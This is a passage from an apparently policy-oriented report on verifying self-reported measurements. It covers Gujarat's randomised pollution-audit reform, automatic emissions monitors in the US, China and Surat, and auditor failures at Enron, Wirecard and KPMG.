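The experiment tested the changes as a package because there were too few plants to test each change separately. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for sampling.

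The second year offers some evidence about the effect of accuracy pay. During 2009, the readings that auditors reported at treatment plants fell from season to season, as they would if the plants were gradually becoming cleaner. At the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began, the readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. The researchers used standard deviations, which reflect how much readings vary between plants, to combine results for different pollutants. For biochemical oxygen demand, which shows how much oxygen waste water will take from a river, a jump of that size would be about 52 milligrams per litre, compared with a limit of 30.

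This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year, despite random assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay at every treatment plant at once, so they had no randomly chosen comparison group without it. They also explained the bonus by showing each auditor a score calculated from the first year's readings. Auditors may have responded to this proof that somebody was checking as much as to the money. The mix of audit firms had also changed, and the number working at treatment plants had risen from 18 to 27.

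The other three changes seem to have had some effect alone. At the start of 2009, reported pollution was already about 0.22 standard deviations higher at treatment plants than at control plants. However, the 80% fall in false reports was measured at the end of 2010, when all four changes were in force, and the experiment has no comparable figure for the three changes without accuracy pay.

There is also tentative evidence that back-checks by themselves made auditors report more accurately. After surprise back-checks began at control plants, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately there. They probably realised that someone could now check their work at these plants too.

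### Whether the plants became cleaner

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at 408 of the plants, including some that had never filed an audit. Their comparison excluded plants in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

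The improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Treatment and control plants barely differed across the cleanest three-quarters of readings, but near the top of the range, readings from treatment plants were more than half a standard deviation lower. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Many of the plants that reduced their pollution still exceeded the limit.

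A few extremely dirty plants in the control group strongly affect the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They prefer the larger figure because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also very high.

The board's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. The researchers matched 8,627 of the board's inspections with the actions it took afterwards. When a plant's pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases. Closure was one of the few quick penalties available, since a criminal case could take years. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little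 to fear from an honest audit report.

The evidence that the board acted on the audits themselves is weaker. Pande and Datla say that from 2007 it cut off power and water to some plants on the basis of audit reports, but Duflo and colleagues describe its review of most audits as a formality. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news article, the state used information from the experiment to enforce its pollution laws. This enforcement cannot have relied on the back-check results after the first year, because the board received only summaries that did not allow it to penalise particular plants, though it did receive the auditors' reports on each plant. The plants may have responded as much to the prospect of penalties as to actual ones, particularly after the High Court's order in 2010.

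About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, although they risked closure. When the researchers looked only at plants that filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that especially dirty control plants avoided filing. Better auditors do not help with plants that avoid filing unless the regulator also pursues missing reports.

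Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant in the treatment group and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. The cost figure includes the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution but not the expense of running it.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, which they didn't get until January 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee. Software assigns their auditors at random, so neither the board's staff nor the auditors can choose who inspects which plant.

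As of 2019 the board had not introduced the on-site back-checks, according to 3ie, and officials read through the audit reports instead. They gave 3ie no reason, but it suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have played a part. The approved changes also left out accuracy pay, so Gujarat adopted only two of the four elements. The researchers had used the back-checks to find out whether auditors were reporting truthfully. Officials who only read a report can spot a missing figure or a suspicious cluster, but they cannot tell an invented reading of 140 milligrams from a real one.

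In *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, India's Comptroller and Auditor General examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It found that chimney readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors, a type of instrument that Surat's later emissions market relies on. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches. Many of the plants were power stations, refineries and other large sites of the kind that engineering colleges audit, so the finding is weak evidence about the private auditors in the experiment.

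The same chapter describes a board that became less able to check the industries it supervised. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of industries it supervised under the main pollution rules rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it took each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so annual samples per industry fell from about 2.1 to 0.8.

Other states were slower to change. Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued an order under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself. But 3ie found in 2019 that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the scheme, had changed its practice. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines and do not require back-checks. Under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits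 assigned by a project's own developer, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### Random assignment in Italy

Reforms that stop the audited party from choosing its auditor are rare, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not even require companies to change audit firms periodically. Italy provides the best large-scale comparison with Gujarat. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their municipality's budget. Under a 2011 law, the state began assigning auditors at random as each existing auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this staggered timing to compare municipalities that already had a randomly assigned auditor with those still waiting.

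Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57% were reappointed for a second term. Both figures then fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities with randomly assigned auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, apparently from properties that had gone untaxed. The effects were larger where the risk of auditor capture had been higher.

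The Italian reform had nothing like Gujarat's back-checks or pay for accuracy, so it suggests that random assignment can help without them. But Vannutelli measured the municipalities' finances, not whether auditors' reports were true. Italian auditors also advise on the budget throughout their term, so they have more influence than an auditor who visits a factory three times a year. Neither study shows what paying auditors from a central pool would achieve by itself.

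Random assignment can also bring in auditors who know less about the place or the work. In small Italian municipalities, the gains came largely from auditors new to the job, so a lack of municipal experience did not prevent improvement, but Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

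## Automatic smokestack monitors in the United States, China and India

The reforms in Gujarat and Italy changed who chose the auditor. Regulators can also try to use machines instead of auditors for routine measurements. A continuous emissions monitor is an instrument fixed in a smokestack that automatically measures pollutant levels all day and sends the readings straight to a computer, so there is no auditor to invent them, as some did in Gujarat.

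However, the operator still owns the monitor and pays the people who maintain it. How far a regulator can trust the readings depends largely on how it handles this conflict of interest.

### What the operator still controls

In a common design, a probe draws gas from the chimney through a tube to an analyser, which measures the concentration of a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide. A second instrument measures the flow of gas up the chimney. A computer multiplies the two measurements to get the mass of pollution emitted each hour and stores the result for the regulator. The analyser alone is enough to check a limit on concentration, but a limit on mass requires both instruments, so an error in either distorts the result.

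Plant staff can interfere at several points. If clean air leaks into the tube, it dilutes the gas, and the analyser then gives a correct reading of the wrong gas. The computer also needs calibration settings to convert the analyser's raw signal into a concentration, much as a petrol pump needs a factor to convert pulses into gallons. In Surat's emissions market, each chimney had two such settings, *m* and *c*:

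reading = *m* × raw signal + *c*.

If *c* is zero, lowering *m* by a fifth lowers every reading by a fifth, and nothing in the record looks unusual. The operator can also switch the monitor off when accurate readings would cause trouble, or run a boiler whose chimney has no monitor.

### The American sulphur dioxide rules

Since 1995 the US Acid Rain Program has capped sulphur dioxide from power stations. A plant must give up one allowance for each ton it emits. Plants can buy and sell allowances, so a plant gains money from every ton it leaves unreported.

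The US monitoring rules are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Two appendices contain the tests a monitor must pass, according to J. J. Keller's *Part 75 continuous emission monitoring*, a compliance publisher's copy of the rules. Every day the plant feeds the monitor gas of known concentration and checks the readings. Every quarter it does this at three concentrations, because an instrument can be accurate at one level and wrong at another. Once or twice a year, a test team measures the chimney gas with its own reference instruments while the monitor runs and compares the results. If the monitor fails a test, its readings do not count until it passes again.

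The tests with known gases mainly check the analyser. The reference comparison checks more of the measurement system and can reveal a leak or a wrong flow figure. It is close to an independent second measurement, but the plant usually hires the testers and knows when they are coming.

An operator with high emissions might prefer to have no reading, so Part 75 makes the plant fill every missing hour with a substitute value, which rises as the monitor's record gets worse. *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), gives the formulas in force in July 2026.

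Suppose a power station normally emits sulphur dioxide at 400 parts per million (ppm), which at its usual gas flow comes to one ton an hour. Its analyser fails for 48 hours, but its flow instrument keeps working. The plant emits 48 tons in that time and would normally need 48 allowances. In the last 720 hours of valid readings, a tenth were above 500 ppm, a twentieth were above 550 and the highest was 700. The maximum potential concentration, an upper limit calculated for the plant's fuel, is 2,000 ppm.

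The number of allowances the plant needs depends on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the past 8,760 operating hours (a full year of running) with valid readings.

| Availability | Substitute for each missing hour | Allowances for 48 hours | Cost of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile: 500 ppm | 60 | 12 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile: 550 ppm | 66 | 18 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading: 700 ppm | 84 | 36 |
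| Below 80% | Maximum potential: 2,000 ppm | 240 | 192 |

For the same two-day gap, a plant with a reliable monitor must surrender 12 extra allowances, while a plant whose monitor is often out of action must surrender 192. If the flow instrument also fails for two days, the plant must substitute a high flow value as well, and the two increases multiply. A plant can avoid these increases by installing a certified backup monitor. The regulator does not have to prove why the monitor failed, which would often be impossible, because the plant must surrender the same number of allowances whether a technician sabotaged the monitor or lightning struck it.

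The rule is lenient about short gaps. At 95% availability or more, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours immediately before and after it. If the plant's pollution controls broke down for ten hours and the concentration doubled to 800 ppm, a gap covering exactly those hours would leave 400 ppm on the record and save the plant ten allowances. Gaps can total 438 hours in 8,760 before availability drops below 95%. Below that level, the plant can still use the average for gaps of up to eight hours.

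Except for the maximum potential concentration, the values substituted for missing readings come from the plant's own earlier readings. If a monitor has been reading low for months, its substitutes will be low too. The rule stops plants from benefiting from missing readings, but only the calibration checks and reference comparisons can catch false readings.

### Chinese power stations and a satellite

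In 2007, China ordered certain plants, mainly heavy polluters, to install monitors. 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites from the end of 2013. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used the readings to study a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide that took effect on 1 July 2014. For coal power stations in most of the country, the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In "key regions", mainly populous and polluted areas around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, it fell to 50.

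The researchers collected readings from 256 power stations in four provinces: Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai. After the deadline, the reported concentrations fell by 13.9% on average. To check whether the air had changed too, they averaged sulphur dioxide readings from a NASA satellite instrument within 35 km of each plant. Most Chinese power stations are close to others, so the researchers could make this comparison for only 35 plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within that radius.

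| Plants compared | Fall in monitor readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 isolated plants | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Outside key regions | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Outside key regions, with at least 70% of local capacity | 26.8% | 27.0% |
| In key regions | 50.9% | None |

These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls. A fall of 50.9% on this scale is about 40% in ordinary percentage terms.

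Overall, the satellite readings fell by about half as much as the monitor readings. That alone is weak evidence of false reporting, because the satellite also measured sulphur dioxide from every other source in the circle. Outside the key regions, the satellite and monitor readings fell by almost the same amount at plants that were the dominant source of sulphur dioxide in their circle.

The result from the key regions is harder to explain innocently. Plants there reported the largest fall, yet the satellite readings did not change. If the two measurements had been related as they were elsewhere, the satellite readings should have fallen by about 33%. The margin of error on the satellite estimate runs from a fall of 19% to a rise of 20%. However, the number of monthly observations suggests that only about seven of the isolated plants were in key regions, and the estimate of the reported fall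 is very uncertain.

False readings are one possible cause, but managers may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, which some sites had. Every reading would then be accurate, but the record would omit much of the pollution. China's monitors also reported concentration rather than mass, so a plant that burned more coal more cleanly could have emitted as much as before. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that nearby factories had become dirtier, and leaving out the winter heating months did not change the result.

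The researchers also looked at gaps in the data, lasting 19 days on average, during which firms reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. In key regions after the deadline, plants' reported compliance improved substantially once the readings resumed. Elsewhere, the readings before and after a gap were much the same. Repairs to the pollution controls could have produced this pattern, but so could adjustments to the monitor. In the United States, a 19-day gap would reduce the availability of an otherwise perfect monitor to 94.8%.

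Many plants reported their breaches instead of hiding them with falsified data. In key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from 100% to about 50% after the deadline, and nearly half of the plants there still did not comply in June 2016. But Chinese law had historically punished falsified data less severely than excess pollution, so plants that could not meet the limit cheaply had a financial reason to falsify their readings.

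### Automating the city monitors

China also automated air monitoring in its cities, where local officials, rather than factories, had a reason to understate pollution. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

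Reported pollution levels rose in more than 70% of cities when the new system started, and the average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. Real pollution is unlikely to jump in so many cities on the day a new system starts, so the earlier figures were probably too low. Part of the increase may be technical, because replacing an instrument can also shift its readings. In their working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

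After the change, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably discouraged some of them from protecting themselves.

### False coal samples in the carbon market

China opened a national carbon market for power stations in July 2021. Plants calculated their carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of coal they burned and its carbon content, which a laboratory measured from samples. A plant that emitted too much for each unit of electricity had to buy allowances. At the time, a plant that had not tested its coal had to assume a high carbon content, so a missing sample could be expensive. The rule served the same purpose as the American substitute values.

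Some plants had not kept the monthly samples they needed for 2019 and 2020. According to S&P Global (2022), the environment ministry found that Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing consultancy, knew this and advised them to prepare fake samples. In its contracts, the firm promised to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits. Reports of falsification by the firm had appeared in July 2021, the month the market opened, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*.

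The ministry sent 31 teams to check emissions reports between October and December 2021. In March 2022 it named four firms. *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) reports that Zhongtan Nengtou and a laboratory in Liaoning had issued monthly test reports for plants that did not send in samples every month, and had falsified the dates. Even if a laboratory measures the carbon in a sample perfectly, the emissions figure can be false, because the sample may not come from the coal that the plant burned.

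The other two firms were supposed to check the plants' figures. At SinoCarbon, the staff who signed the verification reports had not done the verification. At Qingdao Xinuo, staff on site visits walked around and took photographs, and the firm claimed to have checked coal-testing records that did not exist. SinoCarbon blamed quarantine rules during the COVID-19 pandemic and said its clients had deceived it with false documents. The ministry disclosed no punishments at the time. An official promised inspections in which both the inspectors and the companies they visited would be chosen at random.

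### China's current rules

A regulation on environmental monitoring took effect in China on 1 January 2026. It distinguishes monitoring by public authorities from the self-monitoring required of companies, and introduces penalties, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*. A separate chapter covers technical service firms, including testing laboratories, as Enviliance's *China Issues “Regulation on Ecological Environment Monitoring,” Effective January 1, 2026* notes. Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* (2026) describes closer legal control of every step from the sampling point to the final record.

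Chinese courts can also treat falsifying data from an automatic monitor as the crime of polluting the environment, which carries up to three years in prison in ordinary cases and longer in serious ones. In March 2026 China's highest court and top prosecutors changed the rules on who can commit this crime and which pollutants it covers, according to GMT8 Press' *The amendment of the two regulations on judicial interpretation* (2026). A five-year plan published that July calls for tighter oversight of companies' self-monitoring, as Enviliance's *China Unveils 15th Five-Year Plan for Ecological Environmental Monitoring* reports.

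The threat of prison makes it less likely that operators will be better off lying than admitting to a breach, provided inspectors can find the false data. Inspectors can use the satellite comparison to find a suspicious region, but not to identify the plant responsible in a crowded industrial area.

### The particulate market in Surat

In 2019 Gujarat's pollution board opened the world's first market for particulate emissions in Surat, a city of about 7 million people. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the market as a randomised experiment. Three of the four researchers had also run the experiment with Gujarat's auditors. The team helped to design the market and sat on the committee that supervised it.

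All 318 plants in the experiment had to install monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules, with a concentration limit and occasional visits. Plants in the market needed a permit for every kilogram they emitted. The board gave out 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade permits with each other. The market ran for ten periods of roughly a month each between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the COVID-19 lockdown.

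Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees per kilogram. At the end of each period, the board fined plants 200 rupees for each kilogram they had emitted without a permit, and took the fine from a deposit they had paid in advance. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kg with permits for only 1,456. Its fine of 652,000 rupees was more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. The board also closed the plant for two weeks because it had not paid its deposit.

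#### Monitors without consequences

The board had ordered the first monitors in Surat in 2013, but the rollout took until 2019. According to the 2023 version of *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, getting plants to run the monitors often enough to produce reliable data was a bigger problem than installing them.

During the rollout, the researchers tested whether the monitors had any effect by themselves. They randomly chose which plants would install them first and compared pollution using the board's manual samples. They detected no difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall in pollution of up to about 20%.

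A likely explanation is that, under the old rules, Indian law let the board penalise a plant only on the basis of a sample taken in person. If a monitor showed that a plant exceeded the limit every night, the board could use the readings to plan a visit but not to impose a fine. Plants therefore had little reason to clean up in response to the readings or to falsify them.

#### Missing data in the market

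Once readings determined how many permits a plant needed, operators had a reason to interrupt them. The market therefore had a rule for replacing missing data, like the American one. If a plant's monitor supplied more than 95% of the data for a week, the rule filled the gaps with the plant's average. As more data went missing, it used the plant's higher readings instead. A plant that supplied almost no data for a week was counted as emitting a flat 8.08 kg an hour.

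At that rate, a plant missing one week of data needed permits for 1,357 kg for that week, while an average plant emitted about 1,000 kg in a month. However, a flat rate deters the largest polluters less. Before the market opened, emissions averaged about 3.6 kg an hour but varied so widely that some plants probably emitted more than 8.08 kg an hour. Those plants could have saved permits by sending no data. The American rule avoids this problem by calculating a separate maximum for each plant.

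Plants in the market sent data more regularly than control plants throughout the experiment, although the control plants largely caught up. By the end, average weekly reporting was above 85%.

After the lockdown, many plants had not reopened and were sending no data, so under the replacement rule the market charged them for high emissions that had not happened. They complained, and the board gave them extra permits to cover the difference. Without those permits, 37 plants would have broken the rules in that period. A closed plant and a plant hiding its emissions both produce an empty record, so the regulator needs other evidence, such as electricity use, to tell them apart.

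#### The effect on emissions

Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases, or 97% without the extra permits. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants had met the old concentration limit. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less particulate matter than the control plants, depending on how missing data were filled in. The researchers used neutral estimates for the missing data because the market's punitive values would have overstated emissions from the control plants, which had more gaps.

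Better compliance accounts for only part of the fall, because the board also lowered the cap on total emissions. It had used poor data to set the first cap at 280 tons a month. When the monitors showed that this was too generous, the board lowered the cap in stages to 170 tons.

The result's main weakness is that the emissions figures come from the plants' own monitors. Every kilogram that a monitor missed saved money for a plant in the market but not for a control plant. If some plants in the market made their monitors read low, the false readings would appear in the comparison as a reduction in pollution. A survey offers limited evidence that the plants did more to control emissions. Electricity costs rose by about $25,000 a year more at plants in the market than at control plants. Running filters for longer could explain this, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey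 found no clear increase in spending on pollution equipment.

The researchers estimate that a monitor costs about $5,000 a year to own and run, and that the health benefits of a larger market would be at least 25 times its costs. Gujarat has since begun setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to the news article *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

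### When automation helped

Automation worked best in China's cities, where officials had probably changed the readings after the instruments recorded them and before they were published. Automatic reporting made this harder, and the reported pollution levels rose at once. It could not have helped in the same way with the coal samples, which were falsified before anyone measured them. The power stations in China's key regions may have had the same problem, if staff interfered with the gas reaching the analyser or moved production to boilers without monitors.

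In Surat, the monitors made a difference only when the board could charge plants for the emissions recorded. But such charges also give plants more reason to falsify readings, and heavy penalties for missing data add to that incentive. China's carbon market penalised missing coal tests before it had a reliable way to check where samples came from, and some plants supplied fake samples. A regulator that penalises missing data therefore also needs to check what reaches the sensor, using a reference instrument or another independent measurement. The same would apply to the power sensors on AI chips.

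## Financial auditors who missed or tolerated false accounts

A company's annual accounts are also self-reported measurements. The company counts its own cash, sales and debts, and an outside accounting firm checks the figures for shareholders and lenders. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* attributes many of the auditing profession's difficulties to the fact that organisations hire, pay and sometimes fire their auditors. The factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors. But a financial auditor is often a large firm with a valuable reputation, and many of the figures it checks leave more room for judgement than a measurement of soot in a chimney.

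### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, inflated its profits and hid debts, partly by treating partnerships it controlled as independent businesses. In November 2001 it cut $586 million from the profits it had reported since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts every year.

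Andersen had noticed some of the problems. Its auditors proposed corrections of $51 million to the 1997 accounts, and Enron declined to make them. Enron's profit that year was only $105 million, but Andersen judged the corrections too small to matter and approved the accounts without them. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One noted afterwards that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and Andersen kept the client. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its accounting specialists, who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from advising on the company.

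In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that consulting gave clients a quieter way to punish an auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce it, and investors will ask why, but it can cancel a consulting contract without telling anyone.

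In October 2001, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began asking about Enron, a lawyer at Enron's auditor, Andersen, reminded staff of the firm's policy on discarding documents. The partner in charge of the audit then told his team to follow the policy, and they shredded papers and deleted emails until 9 November, the day after a subpoena arrived. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then, the firm had not audited public companies for almost three years.

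An auditor's working papers record how it checked the figures, and without them an investigator may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, made destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### Wirecard's missing cash

The main question at Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, was whether some money was in a bank, whereas Andersen had to judge complicated transactions. In an arrangement called third-party acquiring, partner companies supposedly processed payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence and left its share of the proceeds in escrow accounts managed by a trustee in Singapore. According to *Public Notice Tony Kelly* (2023) from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, an Irish payments company linked to Wirecard also earned most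 of its revenue through third-party acquiring. Irish police later investigated an alleged fraud of about €400 million at the company.

In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, and it became insolvent within days. EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had audited the company since 2009 and had given it clean opinions for every year from 2014 to 2018.

Auditors routinely check a bank balance by asking the bank. The auditor sends the request to an address it has found independently, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. This provides an independent second measurement only if the client never handles the messages. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank supposedly holding Wirecard's money. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots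 from the trustee and Wirecard. Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither of them had ever held an escrow account there.

EY came close to uncovering the fraud in early 2016, when it wrote to the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm about €150 million. Citadelle's director replied in writing that he had held no money for Wirecard at the end of 2015. When EY asked Wirecard to explain, its head of accounting answered that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", as opposed to "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. It arrived the same day, and EY let it replace the first, which had been accurate. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) adds that a Wirecard finance employee later told prosecutors they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

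EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, and that even very thorough procedures may not uncover an elaborate fraud involving several parties. But an accounting professor told The Irish Times that confirmations supplied by third parties were not enough, because auditors must control the whole exchange themselves.

The trustee also depended on Wirecard. In September 2025 a Singapore court convicted the director of issuing 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion. It found that he issued them to keep his business relationship with two Wirecard executives and a British businessman. The court also convicted the businessman of instigating five of the letters. In January 2026 it sentenced the director to ten years in prison and the businessman to six and a half, and both said they would appeal, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals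 Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026).

By 2019 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG, another of the big four firms, carried out a special audit and could not get original documents from those banks. When EY contacted the banks in June 2020, they said that the accounts did not exist and that the documents EY had seen were spurious. Wirecard collapsed that month.

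Auditors already had a warning from the 2003 collapse of Parmalat, an Italian food company. It failed after Bank of America disowned a letter confirming that one of the company's accounts held almost €4 billion. The auditor had sent its request for confirmation through Parmalat's internal mail, so Parmalat's staff could intercept it and forge the reply. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, American rules require auditors to confirm cash with whoever holds it or look directly at the holder's records. Auditors of exported AI servers, such as Super Micro's, also have to choose between relying on the seller's papers and checking with whoever is supposed to have the servers.

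### The stolen inspection list

KPMG's failure in the United States involved the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee auditors. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms by choosing some of their audits and reading the working papers. It keeps the selection secret until the inspection begins.

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections and had made better results a priority. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who soon asked a former colleague for confidential material. She sent it while applying for a job at KPMG, which she got. A third PCAOB employee then leaked the lists of audits the board planned to inspect in 2016 and 2017, according to the SEC's order against the second employee.

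Using the 2016 list, senior staff had colleagues review and revise the papers for the audits chosen for inspection after KPMG had issued its opinions. The SEC's order against the firm found that this substantially improved its inspection results. The revisions did not make the audits more reliable for investors, who had already received the opinions. Volkswagen had similarly run its engines cleanly during a test whose details it knew in advance.

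The scheme came to light in 2017, when a KPMG partner reported the leak after being told that an audit was on the new list. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered staff cheating on training exams. The PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. This was the board's largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

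Record-keeping rules had made the scheme easier. Auditors had 45 days after issuing an opinion to assemble their final file, and KPMG's staff could tidy the papers during that time. The PCAOB has since cut the period to 14 days. After the deadline, an auditor may not delete anything and must date and explain every addition, just as the log in a petrol pump records each change to its calibration. The shorter deadline leaves less time for revision, but the list must still be kept secret.

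### Capture without bribery

Andersen's auditors did not need bribes to accept false accounts. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) offer a psychological explanation they call moral seduction, in which professionals with a conflict of interest are often unaware of how far it has compromised them. An auditor who accepts one doubtful figure to keep a client happy finds the next one easier to accept, and may sincerely believe each time that the client's accounting treatment is reasonable.

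*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), a Harvard Business Review article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes two studies of whether auditors favour their clients. In the first, the researchers gave people identical information about a fictional company and assigned them to act as buyers, sellers or auditors for one side. They offered the auditors a reward for accurate private estimates of the company's value, but the sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. In the second, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the company's accounting than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

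Later experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) also found that taking a side changed people's private judgements as well as their public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their biased assessments.

If this is the main cause, tougher penalties will achieve little, because they cannot deter people from something they do not think they are doing. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of the 2002 article, investors cannot properly allow for a disclosed conflict of interest, and disclosure could even increase the auditor's bias. The remedy would have to be structural, so that the auditor no longer depends on the client's goodwill.

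These experiments used small stakes and imaginary clients, and they tested a single judgement rather than years of gradually accommodating a client. Other evidence suggests that auditors often act knowingly. Auditors in Gujarat who reported readings they had never taken must have known they were inventing them. EY had also seen the problem at Wirecard before it approved the accounts. It wrote to the company twice in March 2017 about revenue that had not been properly proved, and threatened to qualify its opinion, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. It gave a clean opinion on 5 April.

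Moore and colleagues also try to explain why such conflicts survive repeated scandals. In their theory of issue cycles, the public demands reform after a collapse and then loses interest, while the accounting firms have a large stake in the outcome and keep lobbying.

### Reputation and liability

Economists have long been more optimistic. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that an audit firm with many clients has more to lose if it is caught lying for one of them. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in fees, about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion. By the inequality *G* > *p* × *F*, Andersen should have dropped Enron as a client if it saw even a 1% chance that the accounts would destroy its own business.

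The partner who ran the audit had different incentives from the firm. Enron was his main client and his career depended on keeping it, while his colleagues across the world would bear most of the loss if the firm collapsed. A firm's reputation therefore deters false audits only if the firm supervises its partners closely. Andersen instead removed the specialist who objected.

Investors and clients punish auditors after a scandal. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after it admitted destroying documents, with larger falls for clients of its Houston office. Other researchers have since argued that unrelated news, particularly about energy companies, explains part of the drop. A German case gives a cleaner test of reputation, because the law there limited the damages auditors could owe. In 2002 it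 emerged that ComROAD, a technology company audited by KPMG, had invented almost all its sales. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% of their market value, and that more of them than usual left the firm.

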